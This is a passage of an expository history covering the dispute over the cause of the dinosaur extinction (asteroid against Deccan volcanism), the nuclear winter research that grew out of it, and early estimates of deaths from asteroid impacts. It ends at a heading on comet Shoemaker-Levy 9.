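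The timing of the eruptions was the strongest part of the volcanic case. The Deccan eruptions, among the largest in the geological record, occurred around the time of the extinction. The even larger Siberian Traps erupted around the time of a worse extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. Walter Alvarez, who remained convinced that an impact had ended the Cretaceous, wrote in 1997 that he would have dismissed the Deccan match as a strange coincidence if the Siberian Traps had not also coincided with an extinction.

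### Insults and damaged careers

The dispute became personal. In 1988 Luis Alvarez told Browne that paleontologists were "really not very good scientists" and "more like stamp collectors." He also called the astronomer Robert Jastrow, who had sided with Officer and Drake, "not a very good scientist," and cited Jastrow's support for a missile defense program. Jastrow replied that in 1954 Alvarez had testified against Robert Oppenheimer, his former boss on the atomic bomb project. According to Peter Ward, Alvarez also called Clemens "generally incompetent."

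More seriously, unnamed scientists told Browne that people in the Alvarez camp had tried to block McLean's promotion to full professor, and others said the group had tried to keep opponents out of meetings and journals. Alvarez denied the charge about McLean, and the editors of *Science* denied any bias. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beastly Debate* (1988), McLean said that his opposition had endangered his university position. The anonymous charges remain unproven, and if anyone did try to block McLean's promotion, they failed. But McLean had reason to complain, because Alvarez, a Nobel laureate, was calling him a fool in public.

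Alan Rice, a physicist who favored volcanoes, told the newspaper that Luis and Walter Alvarez had once ordered him to sit down when he questioned them at a lecture. Walter Alvarez said that tempers had flared and people had said things they later regretted, but that most had behaved decently. Robert Bakker, a paleontologist who opposed the Alvarezes, said of the geochemists that "the ignorance of these people is simply unbelievable."

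Brysse thinks the paleontologists' resentment mattered a great deal. Outsiders were claiming to have solved the dinosaurs' extinction without studying dinosaur fossils, and Brysse argues that scientific objections often disguised social and theoretical ones. Resentment probably made some paleontologists harder to persuade. But it is not evidence for or against their objections, and several of those objections, such as the three-meter gap, led to useful fieldwork.

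The insults also made both sides more stubborn. Drake told Sullivan that both sides stopped conceding anything once Dartmouth had come to publicly represent the opposition. In late 1988, a few months after his father died, Walter Alvarez called Drake to propose a way to settle at least one of their disagreements.

### Two blind tests

They disagreed about Gubbio. In 1988 Drake, Officer and the chemist James Crocket had reported high levels of iridium up to two meters above and below the boundary there, a span of about 300,000 years. Volcanoes could have released iridium for that long, but a single impact could not. *Dartmouth versus Berkeley*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, said that a narrow band of iridium would favor Berkeley and a wide one Dartmouth.

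In September 1989 Walter Alvarez and Gary Johnson of Dartmouth collected new samples together, with Robert Ginsburg of the University of Miami as referee. Ginsburg writes in *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies* that he and his colleagues chose 16 samples, some of them from other places as controls, ground them up and sent unlabeled portions to six analysts. The analysts included Crocket and the Alvarez team's Asaro.

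Ginsburg announced in 1994 that the results had settled the controversy, but his summary did not include the measurements. A separate study from the Berkeley side, *Iridium Profile for 10 Million Years Across the Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary at Gubbio* (1990), had already covered 57 meters of the rock. It found only one iridium anomaly, at the boundary, though the anomaly had a complicated fine structure. The lack of other anomalies is strong evidence against repeated volcanic pulses of iridium at Gubbio.

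The other test concerned plankton at El Kef in Tunisia, where sediment had built up unusually fast and so recorded the extinction in more detail. Jan Smit, who had studied the boundary at Caravaca, thought nearly all the foraminifera had died at once. Gerta Keller of Princeton disagreed, reporting in *Extinction, Survivorship and Evolution of Planktic Foraminifera across the Cretaceous/Tertiary Boundary* (1988) that the extinctions at El Kef began 25 centimeters below the iridium layer.

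Both helped arrange the test. Ginsburg, Smit and colleagues (1997) report in *Blind Sample Test at el Kef* that Tunisian geologists dug new trenches and took 60 samples, spaced five centimeters apart near the boundary. Ginsburg sent portions of six samples to four specialists without telling them which came from above the boundary and which from below.

Each of the four specialists listed between 45 and 59 species in the Cretaceous samples, but only 16 names appeared on all four lists. Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera*, conclude that the test gave no authoritative answer, partly because the specialists had prepared their samples differently and had not examined the same shells.

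Smit and Keller each found support in the results. Each specialist had recorded some species that disappeared before the boundary, as Keller expected. But when Smit combined the four lists, species that Keller had reported as early losses appeared in the last Cretaceous sample on at least one list. His reading accounts better for the Signor-Lipps effect, because one reliable find shows that a species was still alive, whereas a missing species may simply not have been found. But it depends on the specialists having identified the shells correctly. Scientists also argued about whether the test had been truly blind, and Ginsburg answered them in *Not so blind El Kef test; reply* (1997).

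Al-Sabouni and colleagues have since shown how hard such identifications are. They asked 21 researchers to name the same two sets of 300 modern shells, some from the shells themselves and some from photographs. In each test, the participants were unanimous on no more than about a quarter of the shells.

Arenillas, Molina and colleagues later studied many more samples from El Kef. In *An independent test of planktic foraminiferal turnover across the Cretaceous/Paleogene (K/P) boundary*, they found no significant losses before the boundary and a sudden extinction of most species at it. They allowed that 15 species, about 22 percent, might have survived for a while. When they used only six samples, like those in the blind test, just one species seemed to disappear early.

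### Shocked quartz and a crater in Yucatán

Meanwhile, the evidence for the impact was growing. In 1981 Charles Orth and colleagues found the iridium anomaly in New Mexico, in rock that had formed in a freshwater swamp. The Alvarez team had hoped for such a site on land.

In 1984 Bruce Bohor of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues reported shocked quartz in the boundary clay in Montana. The grains contained several crossing sets of the bands that geologists already knew from impact craters. Other researchers soon found such grains at boundary sites around the world. The quartz was better evidence of an impact than the iridium, since a volcano might bring iridium up from the mantle but was not known to produce quartz like this.

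Some supporters of the volcanic hypothesis suggested that a sufficiently violent eruption could shock quartz. The Deccan Traps were a poor candidate because most of their lava flowed out of long cracks instead of exploding, and heat alone does not produce the bands in shocked quartz. The lava was also basalt, which contains hardly any quartz.

Two geophysicists had already found the crater, though nobody had yet identified it. In 1978 one of them, Glen Penfield, noticed a huge arc under the sea off the Yucatán Peninsula while working on a magnetic survey for Pemex, the Mexican state oil company. An older gravity map of the land showed another arc, and the two arcs together made a circle about 180 kilometers across, centered near the village of Chicxulub Puerto. Pemex had drilled there decades earlier, hit hard crystalline rock instead of oil, and taken the structure for a buried volcano.

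Penfield and Antonio Camargo of Pemex described the circle in October 1981 at a meeting of exploration geophysicists in Los Angeles, and suggested that it might be an impact crater. That same month, many of the scientists most interested in the Alvarez hypothesis met at Snowbird, Utah, to discuss it, and hardly any of them heard about the report. Carlos Byars wrote about it in the *Houston Chronicle* that December, and *Sky & Telescope* mentioned it the next spring, but nobody followed it up. Pemex kept most of its data private, and Penfield could not get the drill samples he needed to prove his case.

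Other scientists looked for the crater by studying the debris. The boundary layer is only millimeters or centimeters thick in most of the world, but along the Brazos River in Texas it includes a bed of sand that a giant wave appeared to have deposited. Alan Hildebrand, a graduate student at the University of Arizona, and his adviser William Boynton studied a layer in Haiti about half a meter thick. It contained shocked quartz and tektites, the glass that Urey had no examples of from the end of the Cretaceous. The thickness of the layer and the size of the pieces indicated that the impact had happened nearby.

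Byars told Hildebrand about Penfield's circle in 1990. They tracked down some of the old Pemex drill samples and found shocked quartz in them. Hildebrand, Penfield, Camargo and others identified Chicxulub as the probable crater in 1991. The supposed volcanic rock was rock that the impact had melted. Williams (2012), in *Do impacts trigger extinctions?*, gives the crater's width as 180 kilometers, close to the 200 the Alvarez team had predicted. The asteroid had landed in a shallow sea on the edge of a continent, where later sediment buried and protected the crater.

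The crater was the right size, but it also had to be the right age. In 1992 Carl Swisher and colleagues used the radioactive decay of potassium to argon to date melted rock from Chicxulub and the glass from Haiti. Both were about 65 million years old, and the difference between their ages was smaller than the measurement error. This result ended most of the remaining argument over whether a large impact had occurred.

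### The review of 2010 and its critics

In March 2010, 41 scientists led by Peter Schulte reviewed the evidence in *Science*. They found that the debris layer thins with distance from Chicxulub, as it should if it came from that crater, and lies at the level of the mass extinction. They concluded that the impact had triggered the extinction.

Nearly thirty scientists, including Archibald and Clemens, answered in a letter to the journal. They complained that no specialists in dinosaurs or other land vertebrates had helped write the review. They accepted the impact but thought that volcanoes and the falling sea level had also contributed to the extinction. The paleontologist Peter Dodson had once made a similar point, saying that the impact's advocates "may have a smoking gun, but some victims died of stab wounds." The surveys of the 1980s had found much the same division.

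Attempts to blame impacts for the other great extinctions have had little success, which supports one of the paleontologists' early arguments. Clemens and Archibald had pointed out in 1981 that nothing in the geological record conclusively linked impacts to extinctions. In the early 1990s the paleontologist David Raup proposed that impacts had caused all five of the largest extinctions. Luann Becker and colleagues claimed in 2001 that gases trapped in carbon molecules showed an impact at the end of the Permian, but other chemists did not find the gases in the same deposits. Becker's group later reported a crater off Australia, but few geologists accepted it. Williams uses the term "Alvarez Effect" for the way one success has led researchers to see impacts elsewhere.

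### The evidence today

The dates of the impact and the extinction now match more closely than they did in 1992. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues showed that the two events happened within about 32,000 years of each other, and revised their date to 66 million years ago. In 2021 another team reported iridium in a core drilled from the Chicxulub crater. The iridium lay at the top of the debris, where dust would have settled last, which ties the crater directly to the iridium layer that geologists had traced around the world.

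Dating the Deccan eruptions has been harder. Two studies in 2019 agreed that most of the lava erupted in less than a million years, starting before the impact and ending after it. Blair Schoene's team, which dated zircon crystals, found four pulses, one beginning tens of thousands of years before the extinction. Courtney Sprain's team used argon dating, found a steadier flow, and concluded that about three-quarters of the lava erupted after the boundary. If Sprain is right, most of the lava came too late to have caused the extinction, although gas can escape long before the lava erupts.

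In 2024, Lauren O'Connor and colleagues looked for the eruptions' effect on climate by studying ancient peat from the United States. The peat contains molecules made by bacteria, and the makeup of these molecules depends on the temperature at which the bacteria lived. The team found that the climate had cooled by about 5°C roughly 30,000 years before the extinction, probably because of volcanic sulfur. It had recovered about 10,000 years later, long before the asteroid hit.

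Researchers have also learned what kind of body struck the Earth. In 2024 Mario Fischer-Gödde and colleagues measured the isotopes of ruthenium, a metal related to platinum, in the boundary clay. The proportions matched those in carbonaceous meteorites, which come from asteroids that formed beyond the orbit of Jupiter. They differed from those in the Earth's rocks, so the Deccan volcanoes could not have supplied the metal. The team also thought a comet unlikely, but scientists have few comet samples for comparison.

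The paleontologists' other main argument, that dinosaurs were already declining, is still disputed. In 2021, Fabien Condamine and colleagues analyzed six families of dinosaurs and concluded that they had been losing species for about 10 million years. In 2025, however, Christopher Dean and colleagues used about 8,000 North American fossils to estimate separately how much of the land dinosaurs occupied and how likely collectors were to find their remains. They concluded that the area had stayed roughly stable, and that dinosaurs seemed rarer than they were because less rock from the end of the period was exposed and accessible.

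New evidence has also come from the San Juan Basin, where Butler's magnetic measurements had once seemed to contradict the asteroid hypothesis. In October 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues dated dinosaur-bearing rocks there to within about 340,000 years of the extinction. The dinosaurs were varied and differed from those living in Montana at the time, so Montana alone is a poor guide to dinosaurs elsewhere. However, these fossils also come from North America, and the record from other continents remains thin.

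Most specialists now accept that the Chicxulub impact was the main cause of the extinction, but they still debate how much the volcanoes contributed. Keller still argues that the volcanoes were a main cause. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, Keller has worked at 150 boundary sites and believes that the impact came 150,000 to 300,000 years before the extinction. Part of the evidence is in northeastern Mexico, where glass beads from the impact lie beneath thick beds of sandstone and the extinction level lies above the sandstone. Keller thinks the sandstone took a long time to build up. Schulte and the other reviewers attributed it to giant waves and underwater landslides, which could have deposited it within days. The iridium in the crater is also evidence against a long delay between the impact and the extinction.

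In 2023 Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller (a co-author, with Gerta Keller, of Schoene's zircon study) made a newer case for volcanoes at Dartmouth. They used a computer model to work backward from records of ancient temperature and carbon, and found that gas from the Deccan Traps could account for the changes in climate without the asteroid. But their results also showed a steep drop in the amount of organic carbon reaching the deep sea at the time of the impact, which they thought the asteroid had probably caused.

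## From impact darkness to nuclear winter, 1980 to today

In 1980 the Alvarez team used the dust from Krakatoa's eruption to estimate that the asteroid impact had darkened the Earth for several years. Atmospheric scientists soon took up the calculation. The climate modeler Stephen Schneider had already pointed out at a 1979 lecture by Luis Alvarez that such a cloud would also cause a short, sharp cooling on land, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). By 1983 some of those who had modeled the asteroid's dust were predicting darkness and cold after a nuclear war.

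### How quickly the dust fell

Optical depth measures how much a cloud weakens a beam of light that passes straight through it. If the optical depth is τ, the share of the beam that gets through is e^(−τ). An optical depth of 1 lets through 37 percent, 3 lets through 5 percent, and 10 lets through about one part in 22,000. For dust grains larger than the wavelength of light, a rough formula is

τ ≈ 3*m* ÷ (2*ρr*)

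where *m* is the mass of dust above each square centimeter of ground, *ρ* is the density of the rock and *r* is the radius of the grains. The same mass of dust therefore blocks less light in large grains than in small ones. If 10¹⁶ grams of dust covered the Earth evenly in grains with a radius of one micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter), the optical depth would be about 12. If those grains stuck together into clumps ten times as wide, it would fall to 1.2, and 30 percent of the beam would get through. The ground would be brighter than these figures suggest, because dust scatters much of the light downward instead of absorbing it.

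Dust grains stick together when they collide, and doubling the number of grains in a given volume roughly quadruples the number of collisions. Clumps fall faster than single grains, so a very thick cloud soon thins out. Toon, Pollack and colleagues (1982) simulated both processes in *Evolution of an impact-generated dust cloud and its effects on the atmosphere* and found that large quantities of dust would stay up for only three to six months.

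For the same reason, a much bigger impact would not cause a much longer night. The team found that 10¹⁷ grams of dust, about a hundredth of the mass of the boundary clay, would cause darkness and cold very similar to what far larger amounts would cause. Photosynthesis might fail with as little as 10¹⁶ grams.

The shorter estimate for the darkness did little to weaken the asteroid hypothesis. Floating algae live for days or weeks, so a few months without light would be enough to starve the animals that ate them. Cold offered a new explanation for the deaths of land animals. In 1983 Pollack and colleagues calculated that the continents could have cooled by as much as 40°C for up to a year, while the 1982 model had predicted only about 3°C of cooling in the oceans.

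### From asteroid dust to smoke

Government scientists had worried about dust from nuclear explosions since the 1950s. In 1975 a panel of the US National Research Council judged that 10,000 megatons of ground-level explosions would probably cool the Earth no more than Krakatoa had, though it admitted the estimate was very uncertain.

The asteroid hypothesis reopened the question of nuclear dust. In March 1981 William Moran of the National Research Council saw that a nuclear war, like an asteroid impact, might lift a great deal of dust, and started discussions that led to two meetings of a study panel. At the second, in April 1982, Richard Turco presented calculations of the dust's effects that drew on the unfinished asteroid paper. This account comes from the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to the Council's 1985 report on nuclear war.

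Brian Toon, the asteroid paper's lead author, gave a more personal account in the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022). He said he telephoned Turco after someone at a talk he gave about the dinosaurs asked about nuclear weapons. The two had considered the subject before and found nothing much. Both stories may be true, since more than one person could have noticed the resemblance.

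The idea that smoke mattered more than dust came from Paul Crutzen and John Birks of the University of Colorado. Crutzen, who had warned in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, had been collecting smoke from burning forests in Brazil. When he reviewed the 1975 report, he thought the panel had paid too little attention to fires. He and Birks wrote a paper for a study that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had begun in 1980, and published it in June 1982. In a passage that AZ Quotes reprints, they estimated that smoke would cut noon sunlight by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred. Those factors correspond to optical depths of about 0.7 and 4.6, which range from a gloomy day to near-darkness.

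Smoke matters so much because soot absorbs sunlight instead of scattering it, which heats the surrounding air and leaves the ground dark. Turco's employer had studied fires from nuclear weapons, so he could estimate how much smoke burning cities would make.

### The calculations of 1983

Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. Sagan, who had argued against Velikovsky's wandering planets in 1974, became the group's public voice. The group modeled the atmospheric effects of several dozen hypothetical wars in only one dimension, height. For each war, they estimated the smoke and dust, assumed the particles spread immediately and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, and calculated how much sunlight reached the ground.

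Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. They found that many wars of several thousand megatons could reduce sunlight to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In the baseline case, the land stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war.

The most surprising result was that a much smaller war could cause almost as much cold and darkness. A hundred megatons, less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals, could be enough if all of it exploded in the air over cities. Such explosions would raise little dust, so nearly all the cooling would come from smoke. Past bomb tests had released hundreds of megatons without any noticeable cooling. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) argued that this was because the tests had taken place over many years, in deserts, tundra and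 coral atolls, where they set no large fires.

Toon says that NASA, where he then worked, stopped the group from presenting the research at a scientific meeting because other scientists had not reviewed it thoroughly. Sagan arranged a review, and almost 100 scientists discussed the findings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The group announced the findings that fall, openly aiming to promote arms control. That aim gave critics a reason to examine the assumptions closely, but it doesn't make the calculations wrong.

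### How much came from the dinosaurs

The Planetary Society's *Owen Toon* credits Toon's asteroid research with leading to the discovery of nuclear winter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016), Toon himself called the asteroid discovery "the genesis" of the work. But Sagan told the story without mentioning dinosaurs in his *Parade* magazine article *Nuclear Winter* (1983). He began with Mariner 9, a spacecraft that reached Mars in 1971 during a global dust storm. Its instruments showed that the dust warmed the air and chilled the ground. Sagan, Pollack and Toon then used these findings to calculate how volcanic eruptions cool the Earth, and their results agreed well with measurements.

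The asteroid work contributed a good deal to the research on nuclear winter. Of the five people who wrote the 1983 *Science* paper, all but Sagan had also worked on the 1982 paper on impact dust. They already had a method for calculating how a thick cloud clumps, falls and darkens the ground. The asteroid hypothesis had also persuaded Toon and Turco to return to a question they had dropped. But according to its abstract, the *Science* paper's models came from research on volcanoes, and the asteroid calculations probably grew out of the same research.

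The claim that nuclear winter came from the dinosaur debate is about half true. The debate brought together most of the team and made them look again at dust, but the main cause of the predicted cold was smoke, which Crutzen and Birks had identified independently. The Research Council's 1985 report assumed a war of 6,500 megatons that produced about 200 million tons of smoke but only 20 million tons of the finest dust, the kind that stays up long enough to affect the climate. Without the Alvarez hypothesis, Crutzen and Birks could still have published their paper, and other modelers could have followed it up.

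The asteroid impact was also weak evidence for nuclear winter. In *Use of Climatic Effects of Volcanic Eruptions and Extraterrestrial Impacts*, a chapter of its 1985 report, the National Academies committee found nothing in past impacts or eruptions that clearly supported or refuted nuclear winter. The asteroid impact had released more than 10,000 times as much energy as the assumed war, and historic volcanic eruptions had not set off large fires. Impacts with about as much energy as the war should happen roughly once every 100,000 years, but a few cold years afterward would be hard to detect in rock.

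### Nuclear winter or nuclear fall?

The biggest weakness of the 1983 model was that it had no winds or geography, so it left out how air from the slowly cooling oceans warms the land. The first three-dimensional results were still alarming. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, assumed that smoke with an absorption optical depth of three stayed over the middle latitudes for one to three weeks. They found that the interiors of continents could fall well below freezing within days, in any season.

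Two years later, Starley Thompson and Schneider wrote in a widely read *Foreign Affairs* article that the likely result was closer to a "nuclear fall" than a winter. They still expected severe damage, but no longer thought an apocalyptic freeze was likely. Curt Covey and colleagues made the same correction for asteroid impacts. In *Global environmental effects of impact-generated aerosols*, they put impact dust into a three-dimensional model and found that heat from the oceans substantially reduced the cooling on land.

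Toon later replied that Thompson and Schneider had run their model for only about 20 days and had published in a magazine without scientific reviewers. He said other researchers had suggested many corrections, some making the cooling milder and some making it worse, so the original result had more or less survived. His point about the 20 days is good because such a short run cannot show how long the cold would last. When Alan Robock used a simpler model in 1984 that could cover several years, the effects lasted for years. But 20 days is long enough to show that oceans and winds soften the initial cooling, which the 1983 model could not show. The complaint about the magazine is weaker, since Sagan had presented his own policy argument in *Foreign Affairs* while the *Science* paper was still in press.

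Crops can fail without a summer frost, so the name "nuclear winter" matters less than it seems to. In the 2000s Toon, Robock and colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Assuming that 5 million tons of smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, they found that the world would cool by about 1.5°C on average, and by more inside continents. Robock said that food production would fall by 20 to 40 percent for five years. The group also simulated a war between the United States and Russia again, this time with 150 million tons of smoke, and found that temperatures in the main grain-growing regions would stay below freezing for a couple of years.

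These results depend on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but hardly any rain falls in the stratosphere, where smoke can last for years. The modelers had predicted that sunlight would heat the soot and make it rise further. Large forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 and Australia around the start of 2020 let them check this. Satellites followed smoke that entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometers and climbed to 20 or 30 within weeks. This is good evidence that smoke can lift itself, but it does not show how much soot a burning city would produce or how much of it would reach the stratosphere.

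### What remains uncertain about nuclear war

In June 2025 a National Academies committee, formed at Congress's request, reviewed the subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modeling and did not predict the effects of any scenario, so its work neither confirms nor refutes nuclear winter. It also left out radioactive fallout.

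The committee found especially large uncertainties about the fires. Modelers are unsure how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much of the smoke would be black soot, and how high it would rise. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, and some had assumed that the countries at war would use every weapon they owned. The committee thought it more likely that they would use about half. Robock had argued that smaller arsenals made little difference, because the superpowers once had many bombs for each target and still have enough to burn the same cities, but this is true only if they choose to attack those cities. The committee asked for several groups to simulate the same war scenarios with different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

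Ross (2025) described scientists as divided in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Newer work has not settled the matter, but it has added to concern about small wars. In May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented simulations in which a war between India and Pakistan harmed the ozone layer at least as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia (Le Page 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*). For an October lecture announced in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon wrote that blasts could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that failed harvests and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. He added that deaths from environmental changes are hard to predict. He still used the asteroid as an example of a similar but more extreme disaster.

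### Dust, soot and sulfur after Chicxulub

Research on nuclear war also changed how scientists thought about the asteroid. In 1985 Wendy Wolbach, Roy Lewis and Edward Anders of the University of Chicago reported soot in clay from the K-Pg boundary and concluded that the impact had set off enormous fires. The Los Angeles Times' *Dinosaurs and Nuclear Winter* noted that the discovery was relevant to both the asteroid impact and nuclear war. Toon now estimates that the impact produced 15 billion tons of soot, a hundred times what he expects from a war between the United States and Russia. *Acute effects of a large bolide impact* used a three-dimensional model built to study nuclear war to simulate the impact of a two-kilometer asteroid.

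After geologists identified the Chicxulub crater, they had to consider sulfur as well as dust, because the asteroid had struck thick beds of anhydrite, a mineral that contains sulfur. Vaporized anhydrite would have formed a haze of sulfuric acid droplets, making the darkness and cold worse than dust alone would have.

Researchers still disagree about which material did the most harm. In 2017 a team led by the National Center for Atmospheric Research calculated that soot alone would have kept the Earth dark for nearly two years, according to UCAR's *Dino-killing asteroid could have thrust Earth into two years of darkness* (2017). In 2023 another team measured dust grains from a fossil site and argued for fine rock dust. In their model, some of the dust stayed up for 15 years, cooled the Earth by as much as 15°C and stopped photosynthesis for almost 620 days, a figure that Discover's *Did a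 Dust Plume Kill the Dinosaurs?* reports. They did not rule out that soot and sulfur contributed. Soot and dust can each explain nearly two years without photosynthesis, so researchers cannot tell from the length of the darkness which was responsible.

A July 2026 study added heat to the proposed causes of the extinction. Earlier researchers had found that the glassy beads that fell around the world contained only melted rock from the Earth. The new study concluded that the asteroid's own material had instead become a cloud of fine dust, which trapped heat near the ground, as Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth* describes. This fits the discovery of iridium at the top of the debris in the crater. One of the researchers, Brandon Johnson, told Physics World that anything that survived the heat would have faced a long darkness, and the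 dust may have blocked the Sun for as long as decades. That is hard to reconcile with the 1982 calculation, in which grains in a thick cloud clumped together and fell within months. Geologists can't settle the question directly from the rocks because, Toon says, they can date the event only to within about 50,000 years.

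## Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 and the estimated death toll of impacts, 1981 to 2010

After the Alvarez team attributed the extinction of the dinosaurs to an asteroid, other scientists began to ask how likely the next impact was to kill people. In July 1981 Eugene Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop on the subject at Snowmass, Colorado. NASA never published the proceedings, but David Morrison, the astronomer who was arguing with Velikovsky's supporters that same year, later summarized the conclusions in a book with the planetary scientist Clark Chapman. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) still used much the same figures as the workshop for how often objects of each size strike and how large one must be to cause a worldwide disaster.

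Politicians took up the subject after a near miss. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred meters wide, 1989 FC, passed Earth at less than twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers discovered it only afterward. South Plains Astronomy Club's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021) reports that another asteroid, Hermes, came about as close in 1942, but no one noticed because of the war. According to NASA, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics responded to the 1989 pass by urging Congress to have such asteroids found faster and to study ways of stopping them. In September 1990 the House of Representatives told NASA to hold a workshop on each task.

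Morrison chaired the workshop on finding asteroids, whose report for NASA, *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in January 1992. The name came from a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. The report proposed six telescopes around the world, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. They would find more than 90 percent of the threatening asteroids wider than a kilometer within about 25 years, instead of a century or more. The group chose that size because it thought an object between one and two kilometers wide could raise enough dust to ruin harvests everywhere. It saw no urgent need to build defenses, since an asteroid typically makes hundreds of fairly close passes before it hits. A comet arriving from the outer solar system, however, might give only a year's warning.

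### Three thousand deaths a year

To compare impacts with other dangers, Morrison and Chapman used expected fatalities, the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its yearly probability. They assumed that an impact just large enough for a global disaster would kill 1.5 billion people, mostly through hunger, and would happen about once in 500,000 years:

1,500,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 3,000 deaths a year

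In a world of 6 billion people, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million for each person, or about 1 in 30,000 over a 70-year life. Morrison and colleagues also counted tsunamis from smaller impacts at sea, and put the total lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000.

They worked out the toll of smaller impacts on land from the Siberian explosion of 1908. The area of destruction grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. With an average of one person for every five hectares of land, an explosion of *Y* megatons should kill about

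2,000 × *Y*^(2/3)

people. For the Siberian explosion, at up to 20 megatons, this gives roughly 14,000 deaths, although in 1908 almost nobody lived there. For a million megatons it gives 20 million, a small number beside the 1.5 billion who might starve afterward.

| Impact | Average interval | Deaths | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion like that of 1908 | a few centuries | 14,000 | tens |
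| Large impact in the deep ocean | – | about 10 million | hundreds |
| Impact just large enough for a global disaster | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | 3,000 |
| Impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

An impact like the one at Chicxulub would kill nearly everyone, but such impacts are so rare that they add little to the average death toll. Most of the risk comes from objects one or two kilometers wide, so the Spaceguard group wanted to look for those first.

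Chapman and Morrison published their comparison in *Nature* in January 1994. Ball reported in *Beware bolts from the blue* that they thought a person was as likely to die from an impact as in an airplane crash, and more likely than from fireworks, a grizzly bear or a hijacking. A 1 in 20,000 lifetime risk of dying from an impact works out at an average of about 180 deaths a year in a country of 250 million. Between 1966 and 1989, floods killed an average of 142 Americans a year, tornadoes 80 and hurricanes 27. Car accidents killed some 50,000 a year.

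### Objections to the average

The estimate of 3,000 deaths a year is a long-run average that consists almost entirely of one disaster, which may not come for hundreds of thousands of years. Nobody has verified a single death from an asteroid. People use the same reasoning when they insure their houses, though most houses never burn down. Spaceguard cost $10 million a year to run, or about $3,300 for each expected death, so the search would be good value even if it helped to prevent only a small share of those deaths.

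How much to spend on reducing a risk depends on what the spending would achieve, as well as on the average risk. Lembit Öpik, a British member of Parliament and the grandson of the astronomer Ernst Öpik, said that asteroids were as dangerous as Chernobyl. Times Higher Education's *Threats from deep space require deep thinking* (1999) conceded that the risk to any one person might be about the same, but objected that this did not determine how much effort to devote to either.

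The average of 3,000 deaths a year can even be used to argue against asteroid research. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, a radar astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared it with the 3 million deaths smoking caused each year and a similar number of small children who died of diarrhea and dehydration. By that measure, the money should go to those problems. The end of civilization is arguably a different kind of loss from any number of separate deaths. Sagan and Ostro took this argument seriously but pointed out that it applies equally to new pandemics or runaway global warming. Nobody had shown that an impact was the most likely of these disasters in the next few centuries. This is a good reason to study the others as well, but it doesn't justify skipping a cheap asteroid survey, which Sagan and Ostro supported.

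The estimate also depends on how large an object must be to cause a global catastrophe, which nobody could measure. Chapman and Morrison defined such a catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, so the 1.5 billion deaths were an assumption. They settled on a threshold of 500,000 megatons but allowed for anything from 50,000 to 5 million, or objects from just under one kilometer wide to just under four. Such impacts would happen every 100,000 years and kill an average of 15,000 people a year at the lowest threshold, compared with once in several million years and a few hundred deaths a year at the highest. Morrison and colleagues put the lifetime risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the *Nature* paper allowed slightly more uncertainty. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* does the same calculation with one global disaster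 per million years, which halves the risk.

Morrison and colleagues replied that the advice to look for the largest objects first holds across the whole range. They were mostly right, because a search for everything wider than a kilometer would find nearly all the objects in question. The comparisons with everyday hazards are less reliable, because at a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, impacts would kill an average of about 36 Americans a year, fewer than floods or tornadoes.

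Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, had found that experts' ratings of risk closely follow expected deaths, while other people also respond to dread, lack of control and the chance of a catastrophe. After *Newsweek* put asteroids on its cover in November 1992, he had 200 students at the University of Oregon read seven pages of press coverage and then rate 24 hazards. They ranked impacts 14th as a risk to the American public, above floods and air travel but below earthquakes and hurricanes. They modestly supported searching for asteroids and largely opposed weapons in space, even to deflect one.

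Some of their answers were mistaken. Told that scientists expected a civilization-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38 percent agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. Impacts come at random, so a long average interval does not mean the next one is far off. If the interval is 500,000 years, the chance in the next century is 1 in 5,000. But it is not an arithmetic error to think that a billion deaths at once are worse than a billion spread over the ages, and calculating expected fatalities cannot refute that view.

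### The comet that hit Jupiter

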